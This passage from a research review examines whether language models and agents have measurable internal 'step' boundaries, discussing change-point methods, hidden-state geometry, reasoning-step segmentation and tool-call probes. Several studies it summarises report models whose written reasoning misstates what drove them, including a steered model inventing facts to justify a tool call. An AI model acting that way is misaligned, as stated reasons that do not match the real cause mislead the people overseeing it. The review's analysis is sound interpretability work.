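Here h(t) is the hidden state for token t. A variant called the cosine update compares the directions of the two vectors but not their lengths.

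Curvature measures how sharply the path from state to state turns:

curvature(t) = 1 − cos θ(t)

where θ(t) is the angle between the step into h(t) and the step out of it. Curvature is 0 if the path goes straight on, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it doubles back.

Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how step length and curvature differ. If a state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (6, 0), the second step is five times as long as the first, but the curvature is zero, so a search for turns would miss the change. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the path turns at a right angle, but a search for long steps would miss the turn because both steps are equally long.

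Both measures use just two or three neighbouring states, so a single odd word can produce a high value. Change-point detection compares whole stretches of the record instead. It looks for the division that minimises

total cost = Σ misfit(segment) + β × number of cuts

The misfit is often the sum of squared differences between each state and the average of its segment. Adding a cut never increases the misfit, so without the penalty β the best division would have a cut at every gap.

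### How the penalty sets the number of boundaries

Suppose the researchers in the invented repair compress each turn's average hidden state into one number, and the 12 turns give 1, 3, 7, 9, 8, 7, 9, 4, 6, 5, 4 and 6. With no cuts, the misfit is 66.25. The best single cut, at gap 2, lowers it to 32.5, and adding a cut at gap 7 lowers it to 10. A third cut would save only 2 more. The penalty decides which of these savings are worth a cut:

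| Penalty per cut (β) | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| Above 33.75 | None |
| 22.5 to 33.75 | Gap 2 |
| 2 to 22.5 | Gaps 2 and 7 |
| 1.25 to 2 | Gaps 1, 2 and 7 |

Depending on β, the same record can therefore yield anything from no boundaries to one at every gap. If a researcher chose β to get two boundaries because the agent reported two, the number of steps would come from the agent's report.

Standard rules offer a more independent way to set the penalty for each cut. If the misfit is twice the negative log-likelihood of the data, the penalty for every parameter that a cut adds is 2 under Akaike's criterion and log n under Schwarz's, where n is the number of observations. For 200 turns, log n is about 5.3, so Schwarz's criterion gives fewer boundaries. A cut in the full hidden states adds thousands of parameters because every number in the vector needs a new average, so the result also depends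 on how much the researchers compress the states first.

Trying every division is impossible for a long record. Twelve turns allow 2,048 divisions, but 1,000 sentences allow a number with 301 digits. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) that finds the best one without trying them all. It works through the record from the start and finds the lowest cost of dividing everything up to each point s:

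F(s) = minimum over t < s of [F(t) + misfit(t+1 to s) + β]

Here t is a possible position for the last cut, and the algorithm has already computed F(t), the lowest cost up to t. It sets F(0) to −β so that the first segment adds no penalty.

PELT saves time by discarding positions, without changing the answer. If F(t) + misfit(t+1 to s) is at least F(s), a latest cut at s will do at least as well as one at t at every later point, so the algorithm never considers t again. In the example with β at 10, it has discarded the start of the run and gap 1 by turn 4, so the rest of the search can assume the latest cut is at gap 2 or later. If the number of change points grows with the length of the record, the expected computing time grows only in proportion to that length.

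*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that solves the problem for a range of penalties. This would suit work on agents, because researchers could report the highest penalty at which each boundary is still detected instead of justifying a single penalty. In the example, gap 2 is detected up to a higher penalty than gap 7.

An exact algorithm can still find breaks that aren't there. A series that rises steadily from 1 to 12 has no abrupt change, but a cut in the middle lowers its misfit from 143 to 35, a larger reduction than any cut in the example. Hidden states often drift like this as a text gets longer. The agent's preferences in the grid experiment also formed gradually, and this kind of search would have represented them as a few sharp steps.

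Most of the studies below start with known boundaries and test whether hidden states behave differently there, rather than finding shifts first and checking whether they fall at boundaries. This test is easier to pass, since hidden states can differ on average at boundaries even if many boundaries show no change and many changes fall elsewhere.

### The end of a sentence

When He and colleagues ran stories through Qwen3-4B, they measured local intrinsic dimension, among other things. It estimates the number of independent directions in which the hidden states most similar to a given word's state vary. The table shows where each measure peaked or dipped around the end of a sentence. It also shows how much better the researchers could explain each measure when they considered whether a word ended a sentence, in addition to the word's position, the difficulty of the grammar and the word's fit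 with the four words before it.

| Measure | Pattern | Improvement from adding sentence endings |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | Highest at the last word | Large |
| Curvature from word to word | Lowest at the last word | Large |
| Curvature from layer to layer | Lowest at the last word | Large |
| Cosine update | Highest at the next word | Small |
| Surprisal | Highest at the next word | Small |

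He et al. conclude that the end of a sentence reorganises the model's internal states in a way that next-word prediction doesn't fully capture. Surprisal mostly tracked how well a word fit the words before it. The analysis already included that fit, so there was little variation in surprisal left for sentence endings to explain.

Timing may also be why the added variable hardly helped to explain two of the measures, surprisal and the cosine update. The variable marked the last word of a sentence, but these two measures rise one word later. A second variable marking the first word of the next sentence might have helped a great deal. The results show clearly that hidden states change at the ends of sentences, but they are weaker evidence that surprisal is insensitive to sentence ends.

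Punctuation may also account for some of the effect. The researchers kept the original punctuation and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a word, including any attached full stop. The average for "home." at the end of a sentence therefore includes the full stop, while the average for "home" in the middle of a sentence does not. Comparing sentence endings with words followed by a comma would show how much this matters.

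People reading the same stories one word at a time slowed down at the last word of a sentence. Accounting for sentence endings helped explain their reading times too, so the change in the model has at least a rough human counterpart.

A detector that looked for boundaries at sharp turns in the path of a model's hidden states would miss the ends of sentences, because the path is straightest there.

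### Events in a story

Events last longer than sentences, so a measure that reacts to every word can hide them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders have this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will stand for a concept a person could name.

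Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn from each token separately and apply the same penalty for using many entries at every point in a text. Lubana and colleagues show mathematically that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of concepts needed stays about the same throughout. Neither assumption holds for real hidden states. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in a state, and states varied in more independent directions as the text went on.

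Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into two parts:

h(t) = predictable(t) + novel(t)

A learned attention mechanism builds the predictable part of each hidden state from earlier states, and a sparse code describes the remaining, novel part. The mechanism uses the current state to choose which earlier states to draw on, so "predictable" means that the context can account for that part, not that anyone could have forecast it before the token arrived.

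The researchers trained both kinds of tool on a billion hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries and compared the codes for pairs of tokens. For the predictable part, tokens from the same event had much more similar codes than tokens from different events. For the novel part and for ordinary sparse autoencoders, similarity was generally low even within an event.

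The ordinary autoencoders failed even though they described the hidden states reasonably well. On simple stories, the best of them had a reconstruction error of 0.152, compared with 0.139 for Temporal Feature Analysis. But their codes mostly followed whatever changed quickly. When the researchers grouped a story's tokens by their codes, uses of a word such as "and" ended up together wherever they occurred. The researchers also separated the slow and fast changes in the hidden states and compared each with the codes, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities. The predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones, while ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54. Similarly, slowly changing brain regions matched people's reported boundaries better than sensory regions did.

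The average similarity within events is weaker evidence than it looks, because two tokens from the same event are usually close together. The predictable part of each state draws on earlier text, and neighbouring tokens have nearly all of their earlier text in common, so their codes would be alike even in a story with no events. Comparing equally distant pairs of tokens, some with a boundary between them and some without, would separate the effect of event boundaries from that of distance. The similarity maps are more convincing because they show square blocks whose edges fall near event boundaries, whereas distance alone would make similarity fade smoothly.

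Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found no stable phases in the sparse autoencoder features they tested on mathematics problems, though they did find them in their learned summary of the hidden states. In both studies, the researchers found longer stretches after choosing a method that favours slowly changing information. An agent's steps might likewise be hard to see in its raw hidden states, but it is also hard to justify a particular method without knowing the answer in advance.

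The models in these studies of stories read text they had not written. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models writing their own stories. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another model marked 23,355 events in them and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner life, the relationships between characters or the outside world. The researchers trained probes to predict the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of the current event.

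The probes predicted the labels of at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only each label's overall frequency. But they clearly beat predictions from the text alone only for the next event. So at the end of an event, some information about what comes next is easier to read from the hidden state than from the text. The study didn't compare the ends of events with their middles, so it doesn't show that this information appears at the boundary.

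A model also may not use the information that can be read from its hidden states. Jung and colleagues increased the share of social events in OLMo 3.1's stories by adding the direction associated with such events to its hidden states, and reduced it by subtracting that direction. This worked only at higher strengths and somewhat reduced the quality of the writing. The same approach failed with Gemma 4, although the probes had predicted its next events as well as they had predicted OLMo's.

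### Changing the subject in a list

The clearest causal evidence comes from a much simpler task. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five small models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models tended to name several related animals, such as farm animals, before switching to another group, such as sea creatures. The researchers counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the previous one in a standard list from psychology.

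The researchers found signs of a coming switch inside the models using the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from a middle layer into the words it makes the model more likely to write. While Gemma-2-9B was listing sea animals, for example, the lens might show several others that the model had not yet named. As this supply ran down, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models tested this way, the supply predicted switches better than the number of all the animals left in the category. Words for the next category, such as "water" or "pet", also became more active before the model switched to it.

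Hidden states also carried a signal of switching that generalized across categories. The researchers trained a classifier on hidden states from just before the model named each animal and tested it on categories it had never seen. For Gemma-2-9B, it predicted switches with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. At the switch itself, the AUROC was 0.87. Hidden states moved gradually in the "switch" direction as the model named more animals from one category.

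Some of this early signal may reflect the visible list. A model that has just named five farm animals is more likely to change category, and anyone reading the list could guess that. Leckie and colleagues don't report how well an observer could predict switches from the list alone, so it isn't clear how much the hidden states improve the prediction.

Their intervention avoids this problem. They steered the model by adding the switch direction to its hidden states as it wrote. At layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, this raised the share of animals that began a new category from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 0.07. In every model, the switch direction had a clearly different effect at the most effective layers from control vectors of the same size but random direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching was much harder to reduce than to increase.

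Steering could also push a model towards a chosen category. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B with a vector built from animals in the target category, the next animal belonged to that category up to 68% of the time. When they used a vector for the category's label, it did so up to 45% of the time.

Part of the drop in switching may have occurred because the intervention was large enough to disrupt the model's ability to keep track of what it had already written. For most models, the added vector was half as long as an average hidden state. The published examples of steered lists contain repeated animals, and the one with reduced switching has cows, goats and pigs over and over.

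Still, an internal change made boundaries appear or disappear in the output. No study has shown this for an agent's steps. In the grid experiment, adding a direction associated with a move changed the agent's choice no more often than adding a random direction did. One reason for the difference might be that changing category is a simpler decision than choosing a move, which depends on walls, keys and doors.

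The models never had to report where they changed category. To test whether such a report depends on the internal change, researchers could keep the list fixed, steer the model as it reads a particular animal, and see whether the reported change moves to that animal.

### Agents, one turn at a time

Two studies have followed hidden states over whole agent runs. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) examines how each layer changes the state it receives. The researchers interpret a layer's contribution as strengthening the existing state when it points in the same direction, and as correcting it when it points the opposite way. In two versions of Qwen3-30B, most layers strengthened the state fairly steadily at turn 1. By turn 5, the middle and later layers alternated much more often between strengthening and correcting.

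Cui and Luo also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this disturbed the layers after it. At turn 1 of a coding task, skipping a layer had mostly local effects, but by turn 4 the effects spread through almost the whole model. Other coding, research and spreadsheet tasks showed the same pattern. They attribute it to the growing complexity of the agent's work.

Longer input might explain the pattern just as well. An agent's context grows with every turn, and the score for skipping a layer is the largest effect at any position in the text. A longer context has more positions where a large effect could occur, so the score would tend to rise even if the model processed each token the same way as before. The pattern also appeared when Qwen3 only read a run that a different model had produced. A useful control would give the model a context at turn 1 that is as long as in later turns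 but filled with material that needs no planning.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, compared successful and failed runs. The agents solved mathematics and coding problems whose details arrived over several messages, or handled simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The researchers took one hidden state per turn, at the last token of the input and before the agent acted, and measured the angle between successive changes:

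κ(t) = cos θ(t)

They call this curvature, but a high value means a straight path, the reverse of He and colleagues' measure. A value of 1 means the state kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means it moved in the opposite direction.

Average κ was lower in failed runs for all six combinations of task and model, by between 0.03 and 0.15. The researchers interpret this as more frequent reversals, but κ can be negative without the agent changing its mind. If every turn's state were a random point around a fixed centre, κ would average about −0.5, because a state that strays from the centre in one turn usually moves back in the next. Alternating between two kinds of input could produce even lower values. If an agent received a customer's message, a tool result and then another message from the customer, its hidden state might move from one region to another and back while the agent followed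 the same plan.

The failed runs may therefore have been repeating themselves rather than changing direction. A second measure supports this, as hidden states spread out more over the conversation in successful runs than in failed ones, although the difference was not statistically significant for the airline tasks.

Liang and colleagues then used these measures to decide when an agent should stop and reason at length. In the customer service tasks, this raised the average success rate from 24.1% for agents that never reasoned at length to 39.6%, and reduced token use. The fairer comparison is with agents that always reasoned at length, which averaged 35.3%. The 39.6% also depends on choosing the better of two measures for each model and task, and the best threshold for κ varied across models and tasks. The remaining gain suggests that these measures help identify moments when more reasoning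 is useful, but such moments could easily fall mid-step.

Neither study can locate a boundary within a turn. Cui and Luo compare whole turns, so a difference between turn 1 and turn 5 could have built up gradually or appeared all at once. Liang and colleagues record the state only before the agent starts writing, so a change during its reasoning would first show up at the next turn, mixed with the effect of a new message or tool result. In the grid experiment, the agent's choice typically settled hundreds of tokens before the agent stated it, within the same turn. To detect such a change, researchers would need to record hidden states throughout the agent's written reasoning.

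## Do the steps in written reasoning mark real turning points?

Most steps in a model's written reasoning do not mark a measurable change in its direction. In one small model's mathematics solutions, fewer than one paragraph in fifty clearly changed the answer the model was likely to reach. Phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" are somewhat better signs of a change, but models also change direction without them and use them when little has changed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering a question in a single response, mostly in mathematics, without the tool results that interrupt an agent's work.

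### Where to cut the text

Researchers do not agree on what a reasoning step is, according to *TRACES* (2026). It lists four main ways to divide the text into steps: at every token or sentence, at paragraph breaks, while the model writes (at special tokens or according to entropy), and by asking a model to do it.

Researchers usually split written reasoning into steps at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) says this works less well if a model uses single line breaks or few breaks. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the practice but acknowledges that few studies have validated it.

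The share of steps that are turning points depends on how the text is divided into steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82% of paragraphs contained a single kind of thinking and about 16% contained two, so some changes happen in the middle of a paragraph. In a sample of 100 responses, dividing by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of pieces with a single kind of thinking from 73% to 89%, but it also raised the number of pieces per response from 112 to 182. If such a response had two real turning points, they would make up 1.8% of the paragraph breaks and 1.1% of the sentence breaks.

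Other researchers split the reasoning at phrases that announce a change. Most of these splits are also paragraph breaks. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites an analysis of mathematics solutions in which about 90% of uses of "Wait" and over 92% of uses of "Alternatively" followed a blank line. The phrases differ between models, so *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) made a separate list for each. Its steps matched those GPT-5 Mini marked 91.5% of the time, and nearly all the errors were missed splits. But GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the phrases, so it was not an independent judge.

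A second model can also split the text into steps. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs the model to keep any numbering or other step markers in the text, and otherwise to split where the writer "stops doing one thing and starts doing the next". The resulting boundaries are therefore a mix of those the writer reported and those the second model inferred. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this method because the splits change when the model repeats the task and the model may alter the text as it copies it.

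For some purposes, how the reasoning is divided into steps makes little difference. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trained models on reasoning divided in three ways and tested them on a mathematics competition. The models scored 61.6 when a second model divided the reasoning, 61.3 when it was divided at line breaks and phrases, and 58.7 when it was divided into fixed lengths. The first two methods may still have divided the reasoning in different places, despite their similar scores.

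The rule used to cut text into steps can also hide an internal shift. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut text at explicit markers and sorted the steps into five groups using the model's hidden states. Each group tended to appear at a typical point in the reasoning. However, their summary of each step added its hidden states to those of all earlier steps, so the numbers could only grow as the text went on. Early and late steps would tend to land in different groups even if the model did the same thing throughout. The method also could not detect a shift within a step, because it summarized each step as a whole.

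### When the answer settles

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) interrupted models every 128 tokens, regardless of where the written steps fell. Each time, they made the model answer and measured the answer's entropy, which usually started high and later dropped to a low level. The table shows how far through the text the drop came, based on 100 problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic.

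| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% |

About two-thirds of the text on easy problems, and a little under half on hard ones, therefore came after the drop. Some of this text was useful, since accuracy kept improving for about 20 more checks, or roughly 2,600 tokens. But the models often produced more than 30% of their text after they had found the correct answer. A model could write steps 7 to 10 of a ten-step solution with little doubt about the result.

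To detect the drop as it happens, the researchers used a change-point method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It keeps a running score:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + Z(i))

Z(i) is positive if the latest entropy reading is more typical of the period after the drop, and negative if it is more typical of the period before. If Z(i) is −1, +1, −2, +1, +1 and +1 for six successive readings, the score goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, so a threshold of 3 detects the drop at the sixth reading. A rule that reacted to the first positive value would have stopped at the second reading.

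This patience matters because uncertainty often rises again after the drop. When the DeepSeek model solved problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, 63% of its responses returned to high uncertainty at least once after first seeming confident. Only 36% changed once and stayed confident. The average curve looks tidier than the individual responses, partly because Xu and colleagues lined up the responses at their sharpest drops before averaging them. This alignment would produce a sharp drop in the average even if the individual curves were mostly noise, but Xu and colleagues also show single responses with abrupt drops.

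The researchers tested CUSUM on two years of that competition (AIME) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stopping the models when CUSUM detected the drop shortened their text by about a tenth on average and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. The reduction in length was small because the researchers set a high threshold to let answers stabilise. A settled answer could also be wrong. On the 2025 competition, the DeepSeek model wrote an average of 19,210 tokens when it settled on a wrong answer and 7,516 when it settled on a right one.

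The 128-token pieces are unrelated to the model's own steps, so the study can't show whether the drop tends to fall at a step boundary.

### Steps that change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step changed the answer the model was likely to reach. At every paragraph break, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original response. The effect of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that share:

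advantage = (share reaching the answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step)

One geometry solution contains two sentences that raise the possibility of a mistake and look equally important to a reader. The first concerns the set-up of the problem, and the share did not change after it. The second concerns the coordinates of one point. The model then found a wrong sign, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

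Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the share. If the true share is 50%, chance alone will typically move the estimate by about 7 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore used the PELT algorithm to find stretches where the share was stable, and pooled the continuations within each stretch. They called a step consequential if they could trace a change in the share to that step alone and the change had at least a 95% probability of being larger than 10 points.

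On test problems in mathematics, 1.8% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote were consequential. The figure was lower in the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at greater length.

These figures leave out gradual changes. When the model reached a wrong answer in thinking mode, its chance of doing so had risen gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Reasoning can therefore change course over many paragraphs, with no single paragraph as the turning point.

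The researchers then asked whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps. Four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters acted as judges and rated the effect of every step. The researchers also trained versions of these models, called critics, for the task. They scored each model's ranking of the steps by its precision, averaged over every possible cutoff in the list. Even a perfect ranking would score below 1 because the labels are uncertain.

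| Ranking of steps | Responses with correct answers | Responses with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling set by noise in the labels | 0.51–0.64 | About 0.6 |

The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Of the 0.5% of steps that the critics rated highest, 55–60% were consequential when the response's answer was wrong, compared with 8–16% when it was correct. Consequential steps may be easier to identify in responses with wrong answers partly because they are often the steps in which the model writes its final answer, which are easy to spot.

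The judges were small by the standards of late 2026. Larger judges did better, so a leading model might do better still, although the trained critics barely improved with size. The task is also harder than judging whether a step is good reasoning, because a judge has to know what Qwen3-1.7B would have done without the step. A remark that helps a weak model succeed may make no difference to a strong one.

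### Changes of mind, in words and without them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b wrote with the output of a probe, which used the models' hidden states to estimate which of four answers they would choose. Another model marked the paragraphs that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses. In these responses, where the model's answer barely moved, it still expressed 0.020 changes of mind per paragraph, almost half the rate of 0.045 in the others. The abstract's claim that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is therefore too strong.

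The timing was less consistent. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability, then for a written change of mind within ten paragraphs. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift on general-knowledge questions, but not on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b, the written change of mind tended to come before the shift. Using different windows and thresholds changed these patterns substantially. Written changes of mind are therefore a sign that the answer was uncertain at some point in a response, but they don't reliably show where it changed.

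Explicit changes of strategy don't reliably coincide with a model's uncertainty about its wording. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million responses and found such a change in 6.3%. In crosswords, responses with higher average entropy were more likely to contain one, but in mathematics they were less likely to. However, an average over a whole response can't show how uncertain the model was at the moment it changed strategy.

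D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found that responses with a change were usually less accurate. The smallest model was correct in 2.6% of responses with a change and 16.4% of those without. Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks, since about five-sixths of the responses with a change were attempts at sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, its accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. They acknowledge that their method, which looks for phrases such as "wait", misses changes that the model does not put into words.

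Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tried to catch those unmarked changes too. They wanted to train models not to abandon promising ideas, so they first had to find the places where models switched. They counted a paragraph break as a switch if either of two conditions held:

- The next paragraph began with one of nine phrases, such as "alternatively" or "another approach".
- Next-token entropy was above a threshold both at the end of one paragraph and at the start of the next.

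In one example, a model got stuck on a problem about regular polygons and began a new paragraph with "Let me think about the coordinates". Entropy rose sharply at the break, where the model switched from geometry to algebra, even though it used none of the nine phrases.

Peng and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model, using 60 responses. They chose the lowest value at which at least 80% of the detected breaks were genuine changes of direction. People judged the clear cases, and a language model helped with the ambiguous ones. Up to a fifth of the detected breaks could therefore be false alarms, and the researchers don't report how many genuine changes the rule missed.

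After finding a switch, they made the model continue its previous idea by suppressing words such as "wait" and "but". If the model then reached the right answer, they trained it to prefer that continuation. The table shows the results on 500 mathematics problems with both signals and with only one.

| Signals used to find switches | DeepSeek 1.5B, accuracy | DeepSeek 1.5B, tokens | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, tokens |
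|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.0% | 4,385 | 91.4% | 4,724 |
| Both signals | 83.6% | 2,691 | 93.4% | 2,139 |
| Entropy only | 82.2% | 2,609 | 93.4% | 3,528 |
| Phrases only | 83.4% | 3,554 | 93.0% | 3,642 |

Using both signals gave the best overall balance of accuracy and length. But this comparison measures how useful the detected switches were for training, not how many were real. The result for Qwen3-8B also depended heavily on the threshold. With both signals but a slightly higher or lower threshold, the model used about 3,500 tokens, roughly as many as with only one signal.

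### Why the signals can disagree

The entropy of the answer shows how sure a model would be if it had to stop now. The continuations show what it would probably conclude if it carried on. Verbal markers and entropy at paragraph breaks are clues to whether it has changed its approach. These can change independently:

| What happens in the reasoning | Uncertainty about the answer | Chance of a correct answer | Direction |
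|---|---|---|---|
| The model finishes a long but routine multiplication | Falls | Stays high | Same |
| It becomes convinced of a wrong answer | Falls | Falls | Same |
| It confirms a settled answer by a second method | Stays low | Stays high | Changes |
| It finds a slip and replaces one confident answer with another, correct one | Low before and after | Rises | May stay the same |

Halfway through the multiplication, the model could only guess the product. But if it nearly always finishes such calculations correctly, its chance of success is high from the start, and no step raises that chance much.

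In the second case, suppose the model first gives equal probability to the right answer and one wrong answer, then shifts to 10% for the right answer and 90% for the wrong one. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, which looks like progress, but the chance of success drops from 50% to 10%. If the model then gives the wrong answer, Du and colleagues' main measure would show that the step made that answer more likely, because it tracks the answer the model gave.

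If an agent's reported steps match one of these signals, researchers therefore can't assume that the steps match the others. In the invented repair, the agent changes its explanation at gap 8, but its chance of fixing the fault might have been high all along if it nearly always found the right code eventually.

### Steps as notes

Written steps may be useful without marking turning points. They can help a reader follow an argument and can store results that the model needs later. Du and colleagues give the example of working out whether a long logical expression is true. A capable model will reach the right answer from any point, so no step changes its chance of success, but it may still need the result of every step.

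Some evidence suggests that boundaries can help a model organise information. *Think in Sentences* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a special marker between sentences. The model paid much more attention to these markers than to ordinary punctuation. The training helped mainly when the model reasoned in writing, and slightly lowered its score when it had to answer at once. Ordinary paragraph breaks may not work the same way, since this model had learned to use the markers.

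But models also write many steps that they hardly seem to use. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much this altered the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the average was at most 0.005 for over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and for nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. These included some steps in which a model appeared to check its work.

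This test can underestimate steps that serve as notes, because the model has to answer immediately after the altered step. A result the model needs ten paragraphs later may have no effect yet. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by deleting steps from the finished reasoning and having the model answer again. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The model could have worked out some of the missing results again, but many of the low-scoring steps were probably neither turning points nor necessary notes.

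## Does a tool call mark the moment a new step begins inside the model?

Tool calls are easy to find in a log, but they don't reliably mark the moment a new step begins inside the model. Researchers can often predict a call from the model's hidden states before the model has written any reasoning about it, although much of their accuracy may come from information in the prompt. Many calls also continue a step already under way. None of the studies below recorded which calls the agents themselves would have counted as the start of a step, so their evidence concerns how a model chooses an action, not how it divides its work.

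### Three moments in a call

Researchers often treat each call as one step because the harness records it automatically. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) defines a step as one thought, one action and the resulting observation. This makes runs easy to compare, but it fixes in advance where steps begin. In the invented repair, the agent reported starting a new step at only two of its 11 calls.

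A boundary at a call could also refer to the moment the agent decides on the call, writes it, or receives the results. In turn 3 of the repair, for example, the agent searches for code that converts between time zones. It decided on that search at some point after reading the display code, but the log shows only the call and the results, not the decision.

The format of a tool call and the text of its result can both shift hidden states in nearly every turn, so the decision to make the call is the moment most likely to coincide with a new step. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that moment.

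### Predicting a call before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, reasoned in writing, and then either called a tool or didn't. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the right response may be a call, a direct answer, a question to the user or an admission that the tools can't help. From BFCL, the researchers took simple tasks that a tool could solve and tasks that none of the tools fitted.

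Probes trained on the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. At the best layer, their AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model's decision may have changed during the reasoning, or the early probe may have been wrong.

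To test whether this signal affects behaviour, the researchers averaged the early hidden states separately for runs with and without a call. They then steered the models by adding or subtracting the difference between the two averages. The table shows how often this reversed the decision at the strongest setting, with 100 requests per cell.

| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
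|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions, so the effect was specific to this direction. But the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had finished deciding before it began reasoning. They could test that by adding the vector only at the end of the prompt, and not during the reasoning.

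Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first. On When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. The reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, or the vector may have had more effect because it acted on more tokens.

After steering, the reasoning often included arguments for the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

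Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how steering had changed the responses. They agreed on a category for 58 of the When2Call cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other five, that it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges were told which response had been steered and in which direction, which may have biased them against it. The "Baby Shark" case still shows that an agent's stated reason for a new step can sound sensible when something else caused the change.

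### How much the prompt gives away

Anyone who read the "Baby Shark" request and the tool list could have predicted that the model wouldn't call a tool. In When2Call, the list is sometimes empty, which makes the prediction even easier. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with predictions made from the prompt alone, so it isn't clear how much of the early signal reflects a decision.

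*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related question: whether a model's hidden states identify the tool a request requires better than the request's text alone. The researchers averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for each tool and matched new requests to the nearest average. A separate text encoder, given only the request, identified the right tool about as well. On a benchmark with ten similar candidate tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, while matching by hidden states was right between 43% and 77% of the time across three models.

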